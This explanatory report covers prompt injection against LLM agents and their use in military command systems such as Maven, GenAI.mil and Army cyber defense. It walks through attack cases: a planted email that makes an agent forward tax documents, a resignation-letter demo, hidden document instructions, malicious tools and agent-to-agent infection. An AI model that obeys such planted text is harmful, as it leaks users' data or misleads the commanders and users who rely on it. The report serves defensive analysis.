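# Prompt Injection and Manipulation of Language Model Agents in Military Command Systems

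## What are prompt injection and language model agents?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to produce text. The attacker places text in the software's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The consequences are largest for agents, which are LLMs that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools such as search, databases or email. An attacker who steers an agent can cause actions as well as wrong answers. Armed forces are buying agents to scan intelligence, draft plans, propose targets and defend networks. Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote in the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that such systems already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defense and critical infrastructure.

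### The agent loop

The model inside an agent only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it does everything else, in a cycle that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for Codex, the programming agent of the company OpenAI:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model receives the prompt as a row of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and generates new tokens that follow on from it.
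3. The new text is either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request that other software do something, such as fetch a file or send a message.
4. If it is a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
5. The software sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add an optional step in which the agent fetches documents from a reference database before the model works out what to do next.

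The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, so a sentence added in the third round is still there in the thirtieth, alongside the user's request, unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space. The software adds a stranger's web page to the context in the same way as a file the user wrote.

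### One stream for instructions and data

Wang and colleagues classify the material that reaches an agent by how much its owner can trust it. They treat the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, and reference databases and training data as less so. Tool results are untrusted because they come from an environment the owner does not fully control. But the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results in a single context. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of separation between inputs with different privileges.

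In the software that Bolin describes, every item in the initial prompt has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that sets how much weight the item should have. Companies also train their models to respect such rankings, an approach that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher role, and it should treat text from a tool as information rather than as instructions.

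The labels, though, are just more tokens in the same stream, and training gives a model only a tendency to follow them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) identifies three ways this can fail. A model can overlook an instruction or mistake its source; it can rank conflicting instructions wrongly; or it can rank them correctly in its written reasoning but still produce an answer or a tool call that follows the wrong one. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured models' internal states and found that models identify who is speaking by how a text sounds, even when its label contradicts this. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found that 32 model configurations followed the user's requirements over conflicting text from a tool in 69.6% of cases on average.

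A model cannot disregard every instruction it finds in retrieved material, because many legitimate tasks depend on such instructions. Wang and colleagues point to agents that must follow a configuration file or choose an action based on what they find. If a user asks an agent to install a program according to its manual, the user has authorized the agent to follow the manual's instructions. The model would have to work out who wrote each instruction, whether the user wanted that writer's instructions followed, and for what purpose.

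### An email assistant, step by step

OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that can open pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks this agent to go through unread email and summarize the key points. The software adds the request to the context, after the developer's instructions. The model first outputs a tool call that opens the inbox, and the software adds the messages to the context. Without breaking into any system, an attacker has placed an instruction among these messages by emailing it to the user. The instruction is to forward the user's tax documents to an address that the attacker controls.

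The software now sends the whole context to the model again, including both the user's request and the attacker's instruction. If the model treats the message as one more item to summarize, the user reads that somebody has asked for tax documents, and no harm follows. If the model follows the instruction, it outputs a tool call to find the documents and later another to send them. Both calls are correctly formed and use tools the user gave the agent, so the software will carry them out unless its designers added a further check, such as the confirmation Atlas is meant to request before sending an email. Without such a check, the user may notice nothing. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that many interfaces show only the final response or a brief summary of the agent's actions, and leave out the information that went into each tool call.

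OpenAI has also demonstrated such an attack on its own agent. An LLM that the company had trained to search for prompt injections found one in the form of an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it opened the email while doing the task and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI used the result to strengthen the product's defenses. The case shows that an attack can succeed even when the user's request is unrelated to the attacker's aim, as long as the agent opens the message during the task.

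### The comparison with SQL injection

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, that a passage submitted for translation could override the developer's instruction to translate it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that this was a security flaw because companies were already building products that joined their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string.

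Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a command into an input such as the name field of a web form. If the website's program pastes that input into its own command, the database also runs the attacker's fragment, which can delete or reveal everything stored there. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately, so the database never interprets that value as a command.

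Willison hoped that LLMs would get something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such inputs, but that it still followed instructions placed in the data input. In April 2023 Willison added that this remedy looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of LLMs.

Early examples of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no contact with the system and plants instructions in material it is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on their own test applications. Planted text could influence which outside services an application called,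 and attackers could use it to steal data or spread the attack to other systems.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. Its author, the centre's technical director for platforms research, is identified only as David C. He considers it dangerous to assume that prompt injection is a form of SQL injection, as many security specialists familiar with SQL injection do. A database processes commands and stored values differently, and parameterized queries enforce that difference. An LLM has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Training a model to prefer certain instructions, or marking some text as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can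 eliminate SQL injection.

David C argues this from how LLMs work and states the conclusion as a strong likelihood. OpenAI supports it despite having a commercial interest in denying it, writing in the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI is more hopeful about how often attacks will succeed, and predicts in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a human employee would. The two positions are compatible because a better model may follow planted instructions less often and still not block every attack. A correctly used parameterized query blocks SQL injection for every possible input, but nobody has an equivalent for text that an LLM must interpret.

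Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose developers had not dealt with the flaw. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection as companies build LLMs into most of their software.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with another long-known problem, the confused deputy, in which an attacker induces a trusted program to use privileges that the attacker lacks. In the email case, the stranger uses the agent's access to tax documents that the stranger cannot open.

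The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an example in which an organization uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. For convenience, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The logs record these actions under the trusted agent's own identity, so the organization is slow to detect the fraud.

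Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it causes. They should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. David C adds that an LLM may be the wrong choice if an organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

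Dong and colleagues distinguish access to information from permission to pass it on. An agent that handles both delivery orders and product support requests can see a customer's postal address each time, but it should include the address only in the delivery order. Conventional tool permissions determine whether the agent may contact the support service, but not whether it may include the address in its message.

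### Kinds of manipulation

People often use "prompt injection" loosely for any attempt to mislead an LLM. Five kinds of manipulation need separate names because they enter a system at different points and require different precautions.

| Kind | Where it enters | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The attacker's own message to the model | The model follows the attacker in place of the developer |
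| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, document, message or other material that the agent retrieves | The model follows the attacker while working for someone else |
| Jailbreaking | Usually the attacker's own message to the model | The model produces what its safety training should prevent |
| Poisoning of training data | The text from which the model learns | The finished model makes biased or worse decisions |
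| Deceptive content | Anything that the agent or a person reads | The reader draws a wrong conclusion from false information |

An indirect injection involves a third party, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as neither the user nor the AI. Researchers have shifted toward studying this form as agents have spread. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 covered direct injection and 20 covered indirect.

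Jailbreaking is the attack people most often confuse with prompt injection, and Willison (2024) objected to the confusion. Under his definitions, which appear in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak is an attempt to subvert the model's built-in safety filters. The difference matters in practice because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still forward a document to the wrong person. Forwarding a document is an ordinary action, so there is no reason for a safety filter to block it.

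Poisoned training data affects the model before anyone gives the agent a task, and carefully controlling the context will not remove that effect. A document planted in a reference database, however, reaches the model through the context when the agent consults it, so the instructions in it are an indirect injection. Wang and colleagues group both as attacks on the supply chain.

Prompt injection has become harder to distinguish from deceptive content. According to OpenAI, early injections could be as simple as a direct order to AI agents in an edited Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent ones resemble confidence tricks played on office workers, with a plausible business reason for every step. OpenAI wrote that, for a filter that inspects incoming text, spotting them becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation". The two still differ in principle,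 because an agent's designers can decide that no incoming report may give the agent orders, but not that the agent should ignore the facts in those reports, which it reads to learn those facts.

### Command systems and decision support

A command system is the people, procedures and software through which commanders understand a situation, decide and give orders. Decision support is the software in that system that informs or proposes decisions that a person then makes, so it sits between incoming information and the commander. An agent used for decision support may have no tool for issuing orders, but an adversary who can steer its summaries, rankings or draft plans changes what the commander sees before deciding. Deceptive content can have the same effect even when the agent works as its designers intended. Other agents, such as those that defend the command system's networks, may have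 tools that act directly, and the confused deputy describes the danger more closely for them.

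## Which armed forces are buying these agents, and what do the agents do?

The US Department of Defense uses or is seeking LLM agents to do office work, advise commanders, and defend and attack computer networks. The table below sorts the programs by what their agents are allowed to do, because this limits what an attacker can gain by steering them. The last column gives the kind of evidence for each program. A solicitation describes software that an armed force wants to buy, while a contract commits money to it. Reported use is the best sign that somebody relies on an agent, though most such reports come from officials who are promoting the programs.

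| Program | What the software may do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil and Agent Designer | Draft reports, analyze documents and describe images on unclassified networks | Reported use, with counts from officials |
| Agent Network | Scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options | Announcement |
| Maven Smart System | Answer questions, analyze documents and recommend actions inside a targeting system | Contract and reported use |
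| COA-GPT | Help staffs work out courses of action | Reported experiment |
| Task Force Lexington | Do the work of network analysts on Army networks, under supervision | Reported use |
| Project Griffin | Carry out defensive actions on Army networks | Solicitation, with two awards due in October 2026 |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Find and disable an adversary's computer systems | Documents sent to potential contractors |

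### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a portal through which service members, civilian employees and contractors use commercial LLMs. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of about three million, and added agents in March 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the agents would start on unclassified networks because most users are there, and would reach classified and top secret networks later.

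Users build the agents themselves with a version of Google's Agent Designer, which writes an agent from a task described in ordinary language. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* reports the first figures, which came from an official. By mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after the tool appeared, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them in more than 1.1 million sessions. A session is one person using one agent once, so the average agent had run about eleven times. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, so many of the others must have had very little use.

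According to the same official, some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Others describe images or analyze financial data and strategy documents. A person should review each draft before submitting it. The agents have an authorization to operate for unclassified tasks only, but staff estimates are used in military planning, so an error in one can have wider effects than an error in a travel form.

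The clearest published example of the portal in use is a report that a short-handed team had to write for Congress. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, described it in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. He told the team to use GenAI.mil, and a week later its members called the result the best report they had written in five years. Glassman did not identify the report, and said there would not necessarily be firm measurements of how much the technology improves efficiency.

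On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the portal. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT launched with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, for document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

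Officials disagree about how many people use GenAI.mil. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the total at 1.7 million and estimated that half a million of them use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, another senior official said it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). By either count, more than half the workforce has tried it.

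The agents may be able to do little despite their wide use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access to the portal, who complained in September that it had no interface for other programs and could not work inside an email inbox. The official also said, "I can't build agents," although colleagues had counted more than 100,000 of them five months earlier. Both accounts could be true if Agent Designer mostly produces assistants that stay within the portal and process what a user gives them. If so, these assistants can do far less than the email agent that could find and forward a user's tax documents, and the number of agents is a poor measure of how much the department has delegated to software.

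### Agents that advise commanders

The department was experimenting with planning agents before GenAI.mil existed. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a project to use agents in planning and wargaming for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. That summer the CDAO awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop agents for national security work. Little of this had reached the field by the end of the year. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, wrote that the impact of AI on soldiers and commanders at the front was "still taking shape". The Army Research Laboratory's planning software, COA-GPT, was still experimental in July 2026, when *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration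 to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) described trials of it at Fort Irwin in California.

In January 2026 the department published an AI strategy with seven "Pace-Setting Projects" meant to deliver results quickly. The second, Agent Network, is the most direct public commitment to put LLM agents into a command system. The department launched it in June with the press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, for Europe, and for Central and South America. Agents will continuously scan "defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department said the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders make every decision.

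Two companies have named roles. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the command-and-control software the project builds on. Lumbra, a much newer firm led by military and intelligence veterans, supplies software that coordinates agents. The department did not give a contract value, name the models, or specify whether the agents can write to the systems they scan or only read them, which greatly affects what an attacker could do. According to the release, testing and evaluation were still to come, "throughout development and fielding", so the launch is not evidence that commanders were using the agents in June 2026.

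In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official outside the project said that many offices are starting to deploy agents and that enthusiasm is high. The official called tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Outsiders may also find the program harder to follow. In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the mission, programs and open solicitations stay the same. But the office also redesigned its website. In Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), experts urged the office to tell the public more, as the CDAO used to do.

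### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the best documented system that advises commanders, and the department has used it in a war. It grew out of Project Maven, which the department founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains the resulting system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

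Maven gathers intelligence and shows it on one map. The US command for the Middle East connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. In the department's public demonstrations, a strike proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognize objects in images, find possible targets in drone or satellite video and mark them with a yellow box.
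2. An analyst reviews the label and selects a target.
3. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using the distance, the time to strike and the fuel required.
4. The user picks one, orders the strike, and then watches the effect through the same interface.

None of those steps requires an LLM. Another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects LLMs to Maven's data. Palantir's documents describe several tools built on it. Maven Threads analyzes documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio gives interactive assistants an organization's own information and tools, so it is the closest match to what this report calls an agent. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build and release functions that run on an LLM. An LLM also helps users search a library of policies on sharing intelligence with allies.

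In an account given to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven is a source for CSIS, former Maven technology chief Sean Batir said that LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. He said they can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models. In Palantir's examples from March 2026, agents analyze detections from another company's software or from drone sensors and recommend what to do next. In such a chain, there are few steps between the LLM's output and the screen where a person orders a strike.

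All but one of the published figures on Maven's use cover the system as a whole, not its LLMs alone. CSIS reported that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. The one figure for the LLMs comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS gives no measurement to support that estimate. These figures show that Maven is heavily used, but not how many of the 13,000 targets an LLM had any part in choosing.

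The number of Maven users has grown from about 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Mazol attributed the latest rise to the Iran war. The department is extending Maven to the National Guard, and *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported wider licensing for the Marines from 1 October.

Funding for Maven has also grown. Palantir's contract ceiling for the system passed $1 billion in May 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Feinberg wrote in the memo that this would provide "stable funding", and that every US regional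 command already used the system. The memo also moved oversight of Maven to the CDAO. For fiscal year 2027, the department has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, but that figure doesn't show how much would go to LLMs.

### Which model runs inside Maven

Maven operates on classified networks, where few commercial models are available. For more than a year the choice was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir brought to those networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. CSIS reported that by spring 2026 SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had also agreed to provide their technology there. The published accounts of these agreements mainly cover who has access and for what purposes, and include little about which tools the models may call. Mazol has since announced that the department will put leading models on its secret and top secret networks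 and into special access programs, its most restricted category.

The department urgently needed the new suppliers because of a dispute with Anthropic. It wanted four leading AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", as Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to the court records summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful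 in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company was considering further review. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", along with about 90% of classified work, and in early October the BBC learned that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported.

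Michael said that Maven's users now work with models including ChatGPT and Grok, and claimed that they prefer ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than both. As a party to the dispute, he had reason to present the change as an improvement. In mid-March, Stanley said in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran and that it would take more than a month to begin the transition. Maven therefore ran on one company's model during part of a war and was running on others within about half a year. Any test of how Maven handled planted text while it used Claude would need to be repeated with the new models, since resistance to prompt injection depends partly on how a company trained its model.

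### Network defense and attack

An agent that defends a network can act on it directly, so one that follows an attacker's instruction could cut off a healthy computer or leave an intruder alone.

Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's operations in computer networks, already uses agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, which began with nearly a dozen people under a colonel. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described the task force's progress in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The task force started with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since designed them for every role in a Cyber Protection Team. It trains the agents in an isolated test environment, where people check and retrain them before gradually letting them work in the Army's part of the department's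 network. Eubank reported that no agent had yet strayed outside its limits, and that the command plans to loosen those limits step by step. His account is good evidence that the agents are in use but weaker evidence that they are safe, because he commands the program and published no test results.

Project Griffin, a separate purchase from industry, began with an exercise on 27 April 2026. Executives from 14 companies considered how the Army should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once during an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the companies. Officials left with about 20 possible projects and chose three, of which Griffin was the first, according to a report by the military communications association AFCEA.

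The solicitation followed in August. The Army asked for a group of agents that take in data from its network sensors and automatically act against intruders, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026). The agents would act through existing security software, such as the Microsoft Defender antivirus tool, and administrators could stop or reverse their actions. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, spoke of agents that respond together with a human operator, or perhaps on their own in the future. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reported that after the April exercise the Army was also considering a "risk continuum", a policy under which the degree of human involvement could vary with the situation.

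Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told companies that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" and asked for help deploying agents without giving attackers more ways in. More than 100 companies or teams submitted proposals. The Army cut them to ten and then to two, and planned to announce both awards on 16 October. A solicitation and an award establish only what the Army wants and who will build it, so Griffin's agents are still planned, unlike those of Task Force Lexington.

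The Army also wants agents that attack. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to potential contractors for a program code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would "autonomously navigate infrastructures," identify targets, and neutralize them. In answers to the contractors' questions, the command said that the program is mainly for offensive missions and that neutralizing a threat could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it.

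David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a halt to AI development, called the idea "incredibly dangerous" and pointed out that AI systems have already attacked computers they were not meant to target. An attacking agent must also read files and messages on machines that the adversary controls, so the adversary writes much of its context. Defensive agents share this problem only in part. Biddle describes the program as nascent. The documents are evidence of intent, but they do not show that the Army has chosen a contractor or used such an agent.

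### Purchases outside the United States

NATO has also bought its own version of Maven, for the command that runs its operations. Its communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, and NATO's announcement listed LLMs among the system's AI applications. CSIS reports that NATO allies use Maven too, but does not name them.

In September 2025 the British Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for decision-making, planning and targeting. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the services access to models from the French company Mistral AI. Neither announcement shows that British or French commanders are using agents that call tools.

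The evidence for Israel and China comes more from journalists and researchers than from official announcements. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was developing an LLM, trained on intercepted Palestinian communications, that analysts could question about people under surveillance. In China, Reuters found in 2024 that researchers with military links had adapted an open model from the US company Meta for intelligence work. In 2025 it found that military tenders referred to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Research papers and tenders show what an armed force is interested in, but they are weak evidence of what its units use.

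Ukraine has more experience with AI in combat than most countries, but its best-known systems use computer vision to recognize vehicles in drone video or steer drones toward a target. Computer vision doesn't take instructions from text the way an LLM does. For all of these countries, there is little public information on the points that matter most for prompt injection: which outside material the models read, which tools they can call, and whether a person must approve the result.

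## How could an adversary's text reach a military agent?

An adversary can try to reach a military agent through anything the agent reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that agents read web pages, emails and database records as part of their normal work. Dong and colleagues add that a planted instruction can change how an agent interprets the results of its earlier tool calls.

The table lists seven routes that published sources name. All the demonstrations in the last column involved civilian systems.

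| Route | Access the adversary needs | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public web material | A page or post that the agent is likely to read | Shown in civilian products |
| Email and documents | An address to write to, or a file that somebody will open with the agent | Shown in civilian products |
| Material from allies | A hostile or compromised partner | Proposed in a military paper, for shared training only |
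| Third-party tools | Control of a tool, or a convincing imitation of one | Hypothetical cases in government guidance |
| Stored memory | A way to get text into what the system keeps | Named in a military paper and government guidance |
| Messages from other agents | Influence over one agent in a group | Shown in civilian research |
| Insiders | Permission to give the agent tasks | Hypothetical case in government guidance |

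Web pages and email are the easiest routes because the adversary needs no access to the military system. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated early attacks of this kind, and Aliya Sternstein described two newer cases in Defense News in late 2025. In one, a researcher hid instructions in a Google Docs file about horses, and OpenAI's Atlas browser followed them when a user asked it to analyze the file. In the other, a researcher warned Microsoft of a flaw in its Copilot assistant that might have let attackers steal data, including emails.

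Attacking through an agent's tools takes more preparation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Whoever controls the tool can add instructions to the agent's context each time the agent calls it. Their guidance also gives an example in which an insider without administrator rights asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

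In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone explains that a model can also retrieve an adversary's text from an external memory. Freestone also cites research on "prompt infection", in which an instruction copies itself from one agent to the next. This route matters for projects such as Agent Network, which uses software to coordinate several agents.

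### Allies and jointly trained models

The evidence for the allied route comes mainly from *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, January 2025). The paper is about allies that train an LLM together without showing each other their data, a method called federated learning. Each country starts with the same model and trains its copy on its own private material. The countries then exchange weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and combine them into a new shared model. They repeat this cycle until the model stops improving.

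Lee and colleagues describe four things that a hostile or compromised partner could do:

- question the shared model repeatedly to extract secrets it has absorbed from other countries' data, such as missile locations
- benefit from the model while holding back its own intelligence
- create blind spots in the model's assessment of a region, a type of equipment or a conflict
- add false statements to its training data, which then spread to every ally through the shared weights

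The paper, which describes itself as a perspective paper, reports no trained model, no attempted attack and no measurement of the defenses it proposes. It says the US Department of Defense is exploring federated learning with its allies, but identifies no jointly trained military LLM in use.

The paper also uses the term "prompt injection" too broadly. Lee and colleagues define it as interference with a model after deployment, as opposed to tampering with training data. But their fourth threat is tampering with training data, and a country that holds back its intelligence isn't manipulating the model at all. The paper makes a plausible case that one bad partner could damage a shared model, but it doesn't address the simpler situation in which an ally passes on a report containing a planted instruction and an agent reads it.

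### Why intelligence work is a hard case

An intelligence service has to read what its adversaries write, so it cannot tell an agent to ignore messages from strangers, as a company can with its email agent. A message may be valuable precisely because an enemy wrote it. Ranking sources by trust, as Wang and colleagues do, identifies dangerous material, but the service still cannot discard it.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of such a system. Its agents combine intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images, and social media posts from civilians who have noticed military movement. They then give analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The enemy produces the intercepted conversations, and anyone can write a social media post. The memo includes misleading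 inputs among the ways an adversary could make such a system misidentify a target.

The public internet is a growing route for adversaries' text. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) worries that US military planners depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations and gauge public sentiment. He writes that Chinese state-sponsored operators already use agents to run false accounts and post in several languages, and that one system can manage thousands of accounts. He fears that military AI platforms will base their recommendations on invented events. He is writing about deceptive content, but the same posts could also carry instructions.

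Freestone would still let armies use LLMs to summarize documents and sort incoming information. He reasons that if an adversary compromises an agent that only marks items as important or unimportant, the worst result is that people miss something important or pay attention to something trivial. He accepts this only where the users know and tolerate the risk. For an intelligence staff that risk can be severe, because the adversary may only have wanted them to miss a warning.

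### What a classified network prevents

How well a classified network protects an agent by keeping outsiders out depends on the kind of harm the adversary is trying to cause. A successful injection can distort the picture that commanders see (a failure of integrity), leak information (a failure of confidentiality), or stop the system from working (a failure of availability).

Isolating an agent's network helps most against leaks to the outside. An agent on a closed network can't follow an instruction to send a file to an attacker, because it has no connection to the attacker. Isolation also prevents a stranger from emailing the agent directly. Ask Sage, for example, is a product that keeps US Army data apart from users' prompts and outside sources. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit who co-founded a security company, compared an injected model there to an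 insider who is "sitting in one room" and cannot carry secrets out of it, in comments to Defense News.

A manipulated agent on a classified network can still mislead commanders and others who ask it for advice, even if the attacker has no connection out of the network. Analysts on these networks need intercepts, captured documents and web pages from outside, so their organizations bring this material in, along with any text an adversary has planted in it. A report from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School warns that hidden directives in the data an LLM reviews can lead to errors that are hard to detect.

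*IL5/6 won’t save you* (2025), by the security company F5, makes a similar argument about the department's accredited networks. Impact Levels 5 and 6 (IL5/6) cover sensitive unclassified data and secret data respectively. Accreditation at these levels protects the network and its stored files, but it does not determine how a model responds to text that arrives by an approved path. A model with read-only access cannot alter records, but it can still reveal or misreport what it has read. F5 sells software that filters LLM inputs and outputs, so it benefits if readers accept this argument. Its examples come from civilian systems, though the reasoning applies to any network that imports text.

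Leaks can also happen within a classified network, where users have different clearances. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) describes an analyst who never sees a restricted document but receives a summary that reveals its contents. The article also notes that agencies may import outside models into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to other networks. This gives a compromised supplier a way in that does not depend on the documents the agent reads.

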